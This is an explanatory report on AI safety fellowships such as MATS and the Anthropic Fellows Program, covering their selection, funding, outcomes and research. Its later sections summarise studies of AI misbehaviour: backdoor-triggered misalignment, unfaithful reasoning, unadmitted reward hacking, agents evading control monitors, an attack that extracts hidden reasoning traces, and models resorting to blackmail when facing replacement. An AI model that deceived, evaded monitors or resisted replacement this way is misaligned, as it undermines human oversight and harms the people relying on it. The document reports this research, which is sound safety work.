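# What mentored alignment fellowships such as MATS have produced

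## What is a mentored alignment fellowship, and how does one run?

A mentored alignment fellowship pays people who are new to AI safety to do research for a few months under an experienced researcher. MATS, which has the fullest public record of any such fellowship, began in 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now runs in Berkeley and London. Its participants are called fellows (formerly "scholars"), and the researchers who choose and direct them are called mentors. Fellows who take part at the same time form a cohort.

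AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to catch and contain the cases where they do not. Some of it is mathematics about idealised agents, but much of it is experimental, such as looking inside a neural network to find out how it reaches an answer. In older sciences, newcomers train through a doctorate. When the fellowships started, however, few universities had alignment groups, and many of the people worth learning from worked at companies such as Anthropic or small non-profits such as Redwood Research, which do not award degrees. A senior researcher there who wanted to take on a junior for the summer first had to find them a salary and a desk. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who organised the summer 2023 cohort, write that MATS exists partly to make this easier by supplying money, housing, offices and logistics.

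### From application to extension

Applicants to the winter 2027 MATS cohort, which starts on 19 January, first choose one or more of seven tracks, including Empirical, Theory, Policy & Governance and Biosecurity. They write two answers of 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advance on the Empirical track then take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and of research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

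Mentors get involved only after that. Applicants choose and rank streams. A stream is one mentor or group of mentors, with a research agenda and the fellows they pick. Mentors read the applications, often interview applicants or set their own work tests, and rank the ones they want. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

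Until recently each stream did its own sifting. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with central review, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned internal analysis, sets out how it worked. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and language models then graded the rest against rubrics. (Applicants, for their part, may not use one to write any of the application unless a form expressly allows it.) On the Empirical track the score was

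0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills,

with technical execution itself half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Research experience far from the chosen streams counted at 0.6 of its value. Roughly the top 600 went forward to the mentors, who made about 120 offers.

A new fellow first settles on a project, and streams differ a good deal in how this happens. In one large joint stream in summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at an opening session, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating preferences. Whoever pitched a project became its primary mentor and made the main decisions on it. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks planned to assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed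 the 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows reported total creative control over their direction, another quarter had taken a project from a list or from their mentor, and the rest fell in between. So a paper with a fellow as first author may rest on the mentor's idea.

Fellows work 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, two or three hours is not uncommon. At the one-hour minimum, a fellow in a twelve-week programme has 12 scheduled hours with the mentor over 480 hours of work. That is not much time to teach judgement, though written comments and shared offices must help.

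Research managers, who are MATS staff, meet most fellows and mentors weekly, help get stalled projects moving and assist with grant applications. In summer 2023, MATS instead employed coaches and kept them separate from anyone assessing the fellows, because a fellow might hide a problem from a mentor who would later grade them. The following winter, MATS replaced the coaches with research managers, who also give mentors structured reports. Mentors presumably learn more under this system, but the support fellows receive is less separate from their assessment.

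Halfway through the program, fellows write a research plan. In 2023, the plan described the danger from AI that motivated the project, explained how the research would reduce it, and set out a concrete schedule of work. One staff member and seven alumni marked the plans. Fellows present their results at a symposium at the end of the program. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, that summer's symposium had ten spotlight talks and a poster session covering every project.

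Most fellows do not leave at that point. They can apply for an extension, a further 6 to 12 months of funded work with more independence. MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that it decides on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones, the plan and the poster. Around 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got an extension, and MATS puts the share of all fellows who continue at about 75%. By MATS's estimate the extension makes up some 60% of the total time fellows spend with it. The familiar description of a twelve-week fellowship therefore covers less than half of what the programme provides, and any tally of output has to make clear whether it includes the longer part. (In 2026 MATS also launched a Residency of 6 to 24 months, which is a separate scheme.)

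### The chain of trust

MATS staff do not claim to be experts in every branch of alignment, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". Advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. MATS oversees each selection.

The winter 2024–25 cohort shows how MATS selects mentors. Eighty-seven researchers applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to have room for 80. To rate the applications, staff listed around 100 possible advisers, invited 30 and recruited 12 from safety non-profits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The advisers mostly scored people in their own fields, so the median application had four reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some applicants who averaged between 5 and 7, to bring in neglected research areas and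 offset any biases the 12 advisers might share. MATS also used the ratings to help decide how many fellows each mentor could have.

This is a sensible way for generalists to run a specialist programme, but a mistake at the first step carries through to every later one. Outsiders have also found that step hard to inspect. MATS at first kept the advisers anonymous, by analogy with peer review, and published only aggregate facts about them, such as how many worked in each field. Readers objected that nobody could assess the advisers' judgement from that, and MATS has since named some of them.

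The second link gives mentors close to a veto. In summer 2023, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and one mentor found no applicant good enough. Rocket and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that mentor time is the programme's scarcest resource, so they would rather reject a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

### Growth, selectivity and money

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with one mentor, the researcher Evan Hubinger. As a final exercise, each participant rewrote and extended an existing piece of alignment research. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and the summer 2025 cohort had 98 and 57. For summer 2026, MATS planned on 120 and 100. The number of mentors has grown much faster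 than the number of fellows, but many mentors now share fellows, so the ratio exaggerates how much attention each fellow gets. In 2026 MATS added its first autumn cohort, bringing the total to three a year. It counted 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 places. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December.

Applications grew even faster. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% counts everyone who entered the first stage; among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. For summer 2026, 2,210 people completed applications for about 120 places, or 5.4%. That rate is probably best compared with the 6.7% for summer 2025, based on 98 fellows and 1,454 completed applications, which would mean that getting in became harder again. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 and 27% for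 winter 2026.

Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will receive $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS also offers a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work and up to $8,000 a month for non-technical work. A summer 2026 fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the full twelve weeks. The extension pays $7,680 a month.

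Most of this money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has backed MATS since 2022, largely with the fortune behind the Good Ventures foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* lists $2,641,368. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, from June 2024, lists $3,382,029, plus $2,321,550 for research projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort. The 2025 cash gifts listed in MATS's own *Financial Transparency* total about $20.9 million, of which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about $20.0 million, or 96%. The same list includes far smaller donations of computing credits from AI companies, with an estimated $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026.

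### The other programmes

Several other programs are similar to MATS, and they differ mainly in how much commitment they require. The terms below are typical but change from round to round.

| Programme | Length | Host | Pay | Intended stage of career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About four months, full-time | Anthropic | Stipend and computing budget | Technical people early in safety research or moving into it |
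| Astra Fellowship | Three to six months, full-time | Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley | Stipend and computing budget | Early and mid-career people moving into safety |
| LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) | About three months, full-time, in small teams | LASR Labs, London | Stipend | Technical people starting in research |
| SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) | About three months, part-time | Kairos, a field-building non-profit; remote | None | Students and working professionals trying research out |
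| AI Safety Camp | About three months, part-time, in teams | AI Safety Camp; online | Usually none | Newcomers at any stage |
| PIBBSS | About three months, full-time | PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence | Stipend | Doctoral students and researchers from other disciplines |
| ERA Fellowship | Eight to ten weeks, full-time | ERA, Cambridge, UK | Stipend | Students and people early in their careers |

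SPAR accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025, about three times the size of a MATS cohort. Accepting that many is far easier when places are remote, part-time and unpaid. These conditions also make a SPAR project very different from an Anthropic fellowship, so evidence about one applies only loosely to the other.

### What fellows achieve and what a fellowship causes

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Even if that figure is exactly right, the credit MATS deserves depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe how many alumni would be working in the field if they had never attended. To use invented numbers, the same 75% could mean that the fellowship added 15 people to the field per 100 alumni, if 60 would have entered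 it anyway, or 55, if only 20 would have.

Fellows vary widely in what they think they would have done without MATS. When Rocket and colleagues asked the summer 2023 cohort, allowing more than one answer, 50% said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a technology company. One fellow expected to have been writing a pure mathematics thesis, probably with no connection to alignment, so MATS may have changed the direction of that fellow's career. Another would have done the same internship with the same mentor, but remotely and in what they described as "a much worse environment". Seventeen fellows also compared MATS with what they would have done instead, and all of them thought the alternative would have been less useful, eight of them much less. But the question was optional, the other 43 fellows did not answer it, and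 those who did were writing to the organisation that had just supported them.

The other difficulty is the selection effect, the part of fellows' success that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did for them. MATS now admits about one in eighteen of those who complete an application, and on its largest technical route it tests applicants for coding ability and research taste before any mentoring begins. People who pass those tests would probably do well at whatever they tried next. If the tests work, stricter selection improves the alumni's record even when the teaching stays the same. MATS became far more selective over the same years in which its fellows' papers and jobs accumulated, so the growing record is not by itself evidence of better training.

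## What research have MATS fellows produced?

MATS counts more than 215 publications by its fellows over four years, most of which report experiments on language models. The publications have more than 17,000 citations in total. Both totals have risen sharply since 2025.

| Where MATS gave the figures | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS call for applicants, autumn 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
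| MATS call for applicants, January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| MATS mailing-list notice, mid-2026 | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given |
| MATS Residency announcement, August 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | not given |
| MATS website, late November 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 papers have at least 59 citations each. That is more than a quarter of the papers, which is a strong record for work this recent. The jump in the summer of 2026 looks odd, though, because citations rose by about 4,700 in a few months while the number of papers rose by about 15, and new papers rarely collect citations that fast. MATS linked an earlier total to its Google Scholar profile, so the jump may come from older, well-cited papers being added to that profile.

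MATS counts a paper if at least one author is a fellow. It has also broadened its label, from preprints in 2025 to "research publications" now. Its public list includes an essay on how to share wealth once machines do most of the work, but MATS names no fellow for that essay.

### Who gets the citations, and who did the work

A few papers have most of the citations. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists eight papers from the winter 2022–23 cohort, with a total of 2,554 citations by 2026. Three of the eight account for 1,903, or 75%. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 19 papers from the following winter, with a total of 1,238 citations. One has 449, the median paper has 20, and the ten least-cited papers have 73 combined.

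Fellows' roles vary between the top papers on each page. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. All five showed sycophancy, giving answers that matched users' beliefs instead of true ones. Training probably contributed, since human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The paper has 757 citations and 19 authors, one of whom, Meg Tong, was a MATS fellow.

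MATS fellow Arjun Panickssery is the first author of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), written with Bowman and Feng. The paper has 449 citations and studies the common practice of using one language model to grade the output of others. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could, to some extent, tell their own writing from that of people and other models. The researchers then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to change how well they recognised their own text. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. MATS's totals count this paper and the sycophancy paper in the same way. They also include RE-Bench, a comparison of AI agents with human experts at research engineering, which has 23 authors, one of whom MATS names as a fellow.

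Those large collaborations are atypical. Fellows are first authors on four of the eight papers from winter 2022–23, on 14 of the 19 from winter 2023–24, and on 16 of the 20 newest entries on the public list. By convention in machine learning, the first author does most of the hands-on work and the last author supervises. A mentor in the winter 2023–24 programme was the last author on 12 of that winter's 19 papers. So it seems that fellows usually run the project and mentors supervise it, much as in a doctorate.

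Mentors propose some of the projects, so author order does not show who had the idea. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda gave applicants to his stream a long list of problems he was excited about.

### Looking inside language models, 2023–24

The early MATS papers that other researchers adopted most widely are about a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its role is hard to identify. One hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron.

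Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, searched for those directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that converts a vector of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Df

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

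‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. After training without labelled data, the autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Automated scoring rated these features as easier to interpret than the directions that rival methods found. The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour, using a standard task in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Sparse autoencoders let them locate the parts of the computation responsible for the answer more precisely than earlier methods did.

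MATS names Hoagy Cunningham as its fellow on the paper. Lee Sharkey, the last author, has been a MATS mentor. MATS lists Cunningham as first author, but the conference version lists Robert Huben first, so author order is weak evidence of who contributed most. Another team published similar results on a one-layer model at about the same time, so the technique probably did not depend on this paper.

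Later MATS cohorts extended the method and then found problems with it. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied it to attention layers, which move information between words in a language model. They estimated that at least 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small do several unrelated jobs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) worried that an ordinary sparse autoencoder may learn patterns in the dataset that the model makes little use of. They changed the training goal to require that the rebuilt activations preserve the model's output, which reduced the number of features needed.

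The more serious objection is that the features may not be the network's real units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, three of them MATS fellows, moved features between autoencoders and found that a given autoencoder's dictionary of features was incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the features and found that these could be broken down further. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether the features are useful by building simple classifiers, called probes, from them under four difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. An MIT thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such probes with probes on the original activations and reported negative results. Sparse autoencoders remain a useful way to explore a model, but it looks much less likely than it did in 2023 that they reveal the concepts the model actually uses.

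Steering was the other influential line of work. If a direction in activation space represents a concept, adding that direction while the model runs should push its output towards the concept. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, which made negative text more positive. Three of the seven authors were fellows, and the first author, Alexander Turner, has been a mentor.

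A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, because the two differ in other ways as well. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. For each of N pairs, they took the activations on an example that shows some behaviour, a⁺, and on one that shows its opposite, a⁻:

v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

They then added c × v to the activations at every position after the user's prompt. A positive c strengthens the behaviour and a negative c weakens it. They tested this on Llama 2 Chat, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and open-ended answers. Steering changed the model's behaviour further even after fine-tuning or careful prompting had changed it, and reduced its general ability only slightly.

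According to MATS's profile of the first author, Nina Panickssery (formerly Nina Rimsky), she did this work under Evan Hubinger in the summer of 2023, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Hubinger and Turner are the last two authors. Turner had led the earlier paper, so the fellows started from an approach already known among the mentors and made it more reliable. The paper had 671 citations by August 2026.

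Later fellows found that steering can have side effects. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy noted that a steering vector's effects are hard to predict, and used sparse autoencoders to measure them. Fierro and Roger applied steering to a model's weights, its permanent parameters, instead of its activations. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then used the difference between the two sets of weight changes to edit the model.

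Fellows also contributed to two other well-known papers of the period. According to MATS, one fellow from the winter 2022–23 cohort co-authored the paper on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". MATS also credits the summer 2024 cohort with contributing to a paper on debate, where two models argue for opposing answers before a judge with less information. The debate paper won a best paper award at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, that summer, so the fellows involved probably did their work before the cohort began.

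### Misaligned models and unreliable reasoning, 2025

By 2025 more of the prominent papers dealt with how models misbehave. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, then asked them about things unrelated to programming. The models sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively or declared that AI should enslave humans, although the fine-tuning data included no instructions to do any of this. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but it was inconsistent even in those models.

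In a control experiment, the same insecure code came with a request for examples for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So the code alone was not the cause, and what it implied about the writer's intentions seems to matter. The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Those models became broadly misaligned only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know it would have missed the misalignment. Daniel Tan, the second of eight authors, was the MATS fellow.

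Yueh-Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the broad effects of narrow training before the training starts. They wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Leading models did badly when just asked for a forecast. The researchers got better results by having a model rate how strongly and broadly each dataset pushed towards misbehaviour, then combining that rating with the base rate of the failure and the target model's existing tendencies. This method did well above chance, but not yet well enough to decide what data to train on.

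Another group of 2025 papers tested whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers hope to catch bad intentions by reading this text, which works only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Haiku 3.5. It was much lower for models built for reasoning, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched on.

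These rates come from pairs of questions that expose a contradiction, but a model can hide its reasons without contradicting itself, so the rates are probably a poor measure of how often reasoning is unfaithful overall. The first two of the paper's six authors were fellows, and Nanda was also an author. The first author, Iván Arcuschin, continued this work with Chanin and other colleagues in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which introduced an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning. Across six models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found known gender and race biases as well as new ones, such as sensitivity to whether an applicant spoke fluent Spanish.

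Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether training could make models' reasoning more honest about reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. They planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and then rewarded the model for following them. After this training, 88% of an ordinary model's responses exploited a hint without admitting it. The figure was 6% for models that had first been taught to mention hints that influenced them. These models still exploited the hints, but they acknowledged the influence in 94% of cases, so a monitor could see it. Two fellows, Andy Arditi and Marvin Li, were the second and third of five authors. The hints were artificial, and a model with a reason to hide something might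 not learn to acknowledge its influences so easily.

### Controlling and attacking AI agents, 2025–26

Much recent work by fellows is in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm. In *Ctrl-Z*, Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent 257 multi-step system administration tasks and set it up as an attacker that would try to secretly download and run malicious code as it worked. As a defence, they had the agent produce some of its actions several times. The extra samples helped to block suspicious code and gave the monitor more examples of dangerous behaviour by which to judge the agent. The best version cut the attacker's success rate from 58% to 7% and reduced a harmless agent's performance by 5%. Four of the eight authors were fellows, and the last author, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, is a MATS mentor.

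Defences that change an agent's actions may work less well if the agent notices. Schaeffer, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *CIAware-Bench*, tested whether 13 models could distinguish their own past actions from a record that a control system had altered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Astra scored between 0.77 and 0.91 across four kinds of task, well above older models. When the researchers told a model that one of its actions had been replaced and asked it to adapt, it became moderately better at evading the monitor. They recommend that anyone testing a control system assume the model can always tell when its actions have been altered. The 58%-to-7% result is therefore best read as applying to the agents of early 2025.

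The same two fellows also worked on an attack that extracts models' hidden reasoning. AI companies now hide their models' full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. They send it to the user's computer in encrypted blocks, which the user's software returns with the next request. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that a provider's models all accept each other's encrypted blocks, even across different users. An attacker can take a block from a strong, well-guarded model, give it to a weaker model from the same company and get the weaker model to write out the contents. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

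Developers often publish logs of their sessions without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The team recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords or other credentials from 315,320 blocks in public repositories. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes. This paper had the most immediate practical use of the MATS papers described here, but it is too new for its citation count to be meaningful.

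Citation counts can also understate the importance of a paper that matters mostly to the people who build on it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to confine what a network learns from chosen data to one part of the network, so that this part can be deleted later. The first four authors were fellows, and the last, Turner, was a mentor. The paper had only 20 citations by August 2026, but it led to a promising treatment for reward hacking.

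Developers can use a monitor to detect reward hacks during training and penalise them, but the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) let the flagged examples change only a small set of extra parameters, instead of penalising them, and removed those parameters after training. This removed much of the bad behaviour, including hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model kept its improvement on the intended task. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters this way and saw a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from examples of hacking. The first three authors were fellows, and the last author, Alex Cloud, had been a fellow on the 2024 paper.

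### How the subjects have changed

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that interpretability featured in 52% of that cohort's final presentations. MATS planned to reduce this share, partly because the programme was large enough to affect the whole field. It had about 60 fellows, and the retrospective estimates that there were about 500 technical safety researchers in the world at the time. Hiring mentors who all favoured one kind of research could have shifted the field towards it without anyone deciding that it should.

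MATS made this change through its choice of mentors. In summer 2024 it took on at least four who worked on governance. For winter 2024–25 it reduced the share of mentors working on interpretability and added more who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. By 2026 it had separate tracks for biosecurity, systems security and people who want to found organisations.

The public list shows how much the mix of topics has changed, though it is a rougher measure than a cohort's presentations. Only one of the 20 newest entries is mainly an attempt to reverse-engineer a network. It studies how a model trained on random walks through Manhattan represents the streets there. A few others use a model's internals for a practical purpose, such as making its safety training harder to remove. The rest cover subjects including employment law, medical privacy, traps for AI hackers and whether an agent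 can work for a set length of time. Whether this spread is better than the old concentration depends on which problems matter most, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

Two papers from October 2026 are examples of the newer governance work. If countries ever agree to limit AI training, inspectors will need to detect secret training runs without trusting whoever owns the computers. Fellows Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham, with Mauricio Baker, examined one option, which is to measure how much electricity a data centre uses.

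In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computation a power meter could miss, as a fraction of the machines' declared capacity. On Nvidia A100 chips the limit was 1.16 in the worst case, so the meter alone could miss more computation than the machines' entire declared capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 if inspectors could also re-run the declared work and apply the strictest of the other conditions.

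*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, followed two weeks later and was more encouraging for inspectors. Large training runs repeat the same step over and over, which gives their power use a rhythm. By tracking this rhythm in simulated data, the researchers caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step was effective. It hid up to 73% of five-minute stretches, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small tests, the disguise also made training need 93% to 267% more computation. The two papers' results are compatible because recognising training is easier than accounting for every calculation. Nobody knows yet how well the method works in a real data centre.

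### Fellows who publish nothing

About a quarter of MATS fellows, and possibly more, have no publications. MATS's internal analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, tracked 199 fellows from the three cohorts between winter 2023–24 and winter 2024–25, and found that 53 of them (27%) had none. The share was 38% among those who did only the main programme and 16% among those who stayed for an extension.

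Some of the difference comes from selection, since MATS chooses extension fellows partly on the quality of their research so far. They also get months more to finish a paper. Later cohorts look worse because they have had less time to publish. In the winter 2026 cohort, for example, 12 of 87 tracked fellows had published after about six months.

The true share with no publication may be higher than 27%, because the tracker doesn't seem to cover everyone. It lists 51 of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 cohort. Some of the missing 12 are probably counted under a later cohort, since the analysis puts people who returned under their most recent one, but others may be missing because they had nothing to track.

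An earlier survey found a similar share. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 68% had published some alignment research during or since the programme, and 32% had not. MATS defined publishing broadly enough to include posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. These were the most common kind of publication, and 45% of respondents had written one. Alumni with nothing to report may also have been less likely to reply.

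Peer-reviewed papers are rarer. Of the 36 fellows who did an extension in 2024, MATS reported that about 75% had published in some form, including blog posts and code. According to the report's summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted by a conference, which would be about 43% of the whole group. The body of the report instead gives 57% as the share of the whole group with a peer-reviewed paper. Only 18 of the 36 answered the follow-up survey, so neither figure is very reliable.

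Some fellows who publish nothing will have done useful work by starting an organisation, advising a government or finding out that an idea fails. Still, mentors seem to have expected more papers. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. In MATS's tracker, 33 of the 51 fellows from that cohort (65%) have a publication of any kind. When they left, more than 60% of the fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

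## What have the Anthropic Fellows Program and smaller programmes produced?

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from it. Fellows study the same kind of model as Anthropic's own Claude, and the company hires some of them afterwards. Their best-known papers are about how language models misbehave. The programme has since expanded into engineering and economics, and its more recent output is harder to classify as safety research.

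### From a pilot to several cohorts a year

When Anthropic announced the pilot in December 2024, it wanted 10 to 15 people to work full-time for six months, starting in March 2025. It was looking mainly for mid-career engineers and scientists who were unsure how to move into safety research. Fellows would not be Anthropic employees, and the company hoped each would produce a paper as first or joint first author.

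Anthropic already had some evidence that this could work. In the previous year its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of these reached leading conferences. One was the prize-winning paper on debate between language models, which MATS credits partly to its fellows and also uses to show what its approach can do.

By January 2026, Anthropic had shortened the fellowship to four months and was running several cohorts a year. It offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic has raised the stipend to $4,615 a week for the economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027. MATS pays the equivalent of $1,600 a week but also covers housing and meals. Constellation, which runs the Astra Fellowship, handles Anthropic's applications and hosts many of the fellows.

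The programmes also draw on some of the same people. Nina Panickssery, who wrote the paper on steering Llama 2 as a MATS fellow, was on Anthropic's list of possible mentors for 2026. Alex Cloud, who worked on gradient routing as a MATS fellow, later led one of the Anthropic programme's most prominent papers with Minh Le. Cloud had already published safety research by then, although Anthropic presents its fellowship as a first step into the field, which it is for some people. If MATS and Anthropic each count someone like him as a success, their combined total will exceed the number of researchers they have trained.

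### How many fellows publish?

Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 advert that over 80% of fellows in its "previous cohorts" had produced papers. Later adverts, including one the University of Chicago reposted for its students, give the same figure for "one of our earlier cohorts". Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the figure to the first cohort. If that is right, and the first cohort was as large as Anthropic had planned, between 9 and 13 of its fellows produced papers.

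The newer figure of 65% is more informative because it covers all fellows so far. It does not show that the programme got worse, because "produced a paper" and "published work" are different measures and the most recent fellows have had little time to publish. MATS's tracker gives 73%, but it covers older cohorts, and many of their members stayed for an extension.

Outsiders cannot easily check either of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* indexes the company's safety research but does not mark which items fellows wrote.

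Anthropic has also been loose about who counts as a fellow. It credits "an Anthropic fellow" with a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. After seeing a handful of examples, the system blocks the whole class of attack. Anthropic calls this a key part of the protections it uses for its more capable models, so it may be the most practically useful result on the list. But the matching paper in the blog's index dates from November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced the fellowship. The method probably came from one of the earlier collaborations, in which case the fellowship can't take credit for it.

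### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text written by another, after filtering out anything undesirable. Cloud, Le and their colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text is unrelated to the trait.

"Subliminal Learning" describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not prevent it. So a developer could check data from a badly behaved model, find nothing wrong with it, and still end up with a badly behaved model after training on it.

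The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the version that exists before any specialised training. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's internal parameters, which only affect a student that started from the same ones. A coded message about owls is a less likely explanation, because a different model should have been able to learn that too. A developer can avoid the effect by using a teacher from a different model family, but this is inconvenient because companies have good reasons to build new models with the help of their existing ones.

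### Agentic misalignment

Another group of fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated businesses, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without anyone's approval. In some scenarios, the model learned that the business was about to replace it. In others, its goal conflicted with what the business wanted. Models from different developers responded with harmful acts, including blackmail.

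The researchers built these situations to put the models under pressure, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. They do show that the problem was not specific to one company's training. The models also did harm without being told to, given only a motive and an opportunity.

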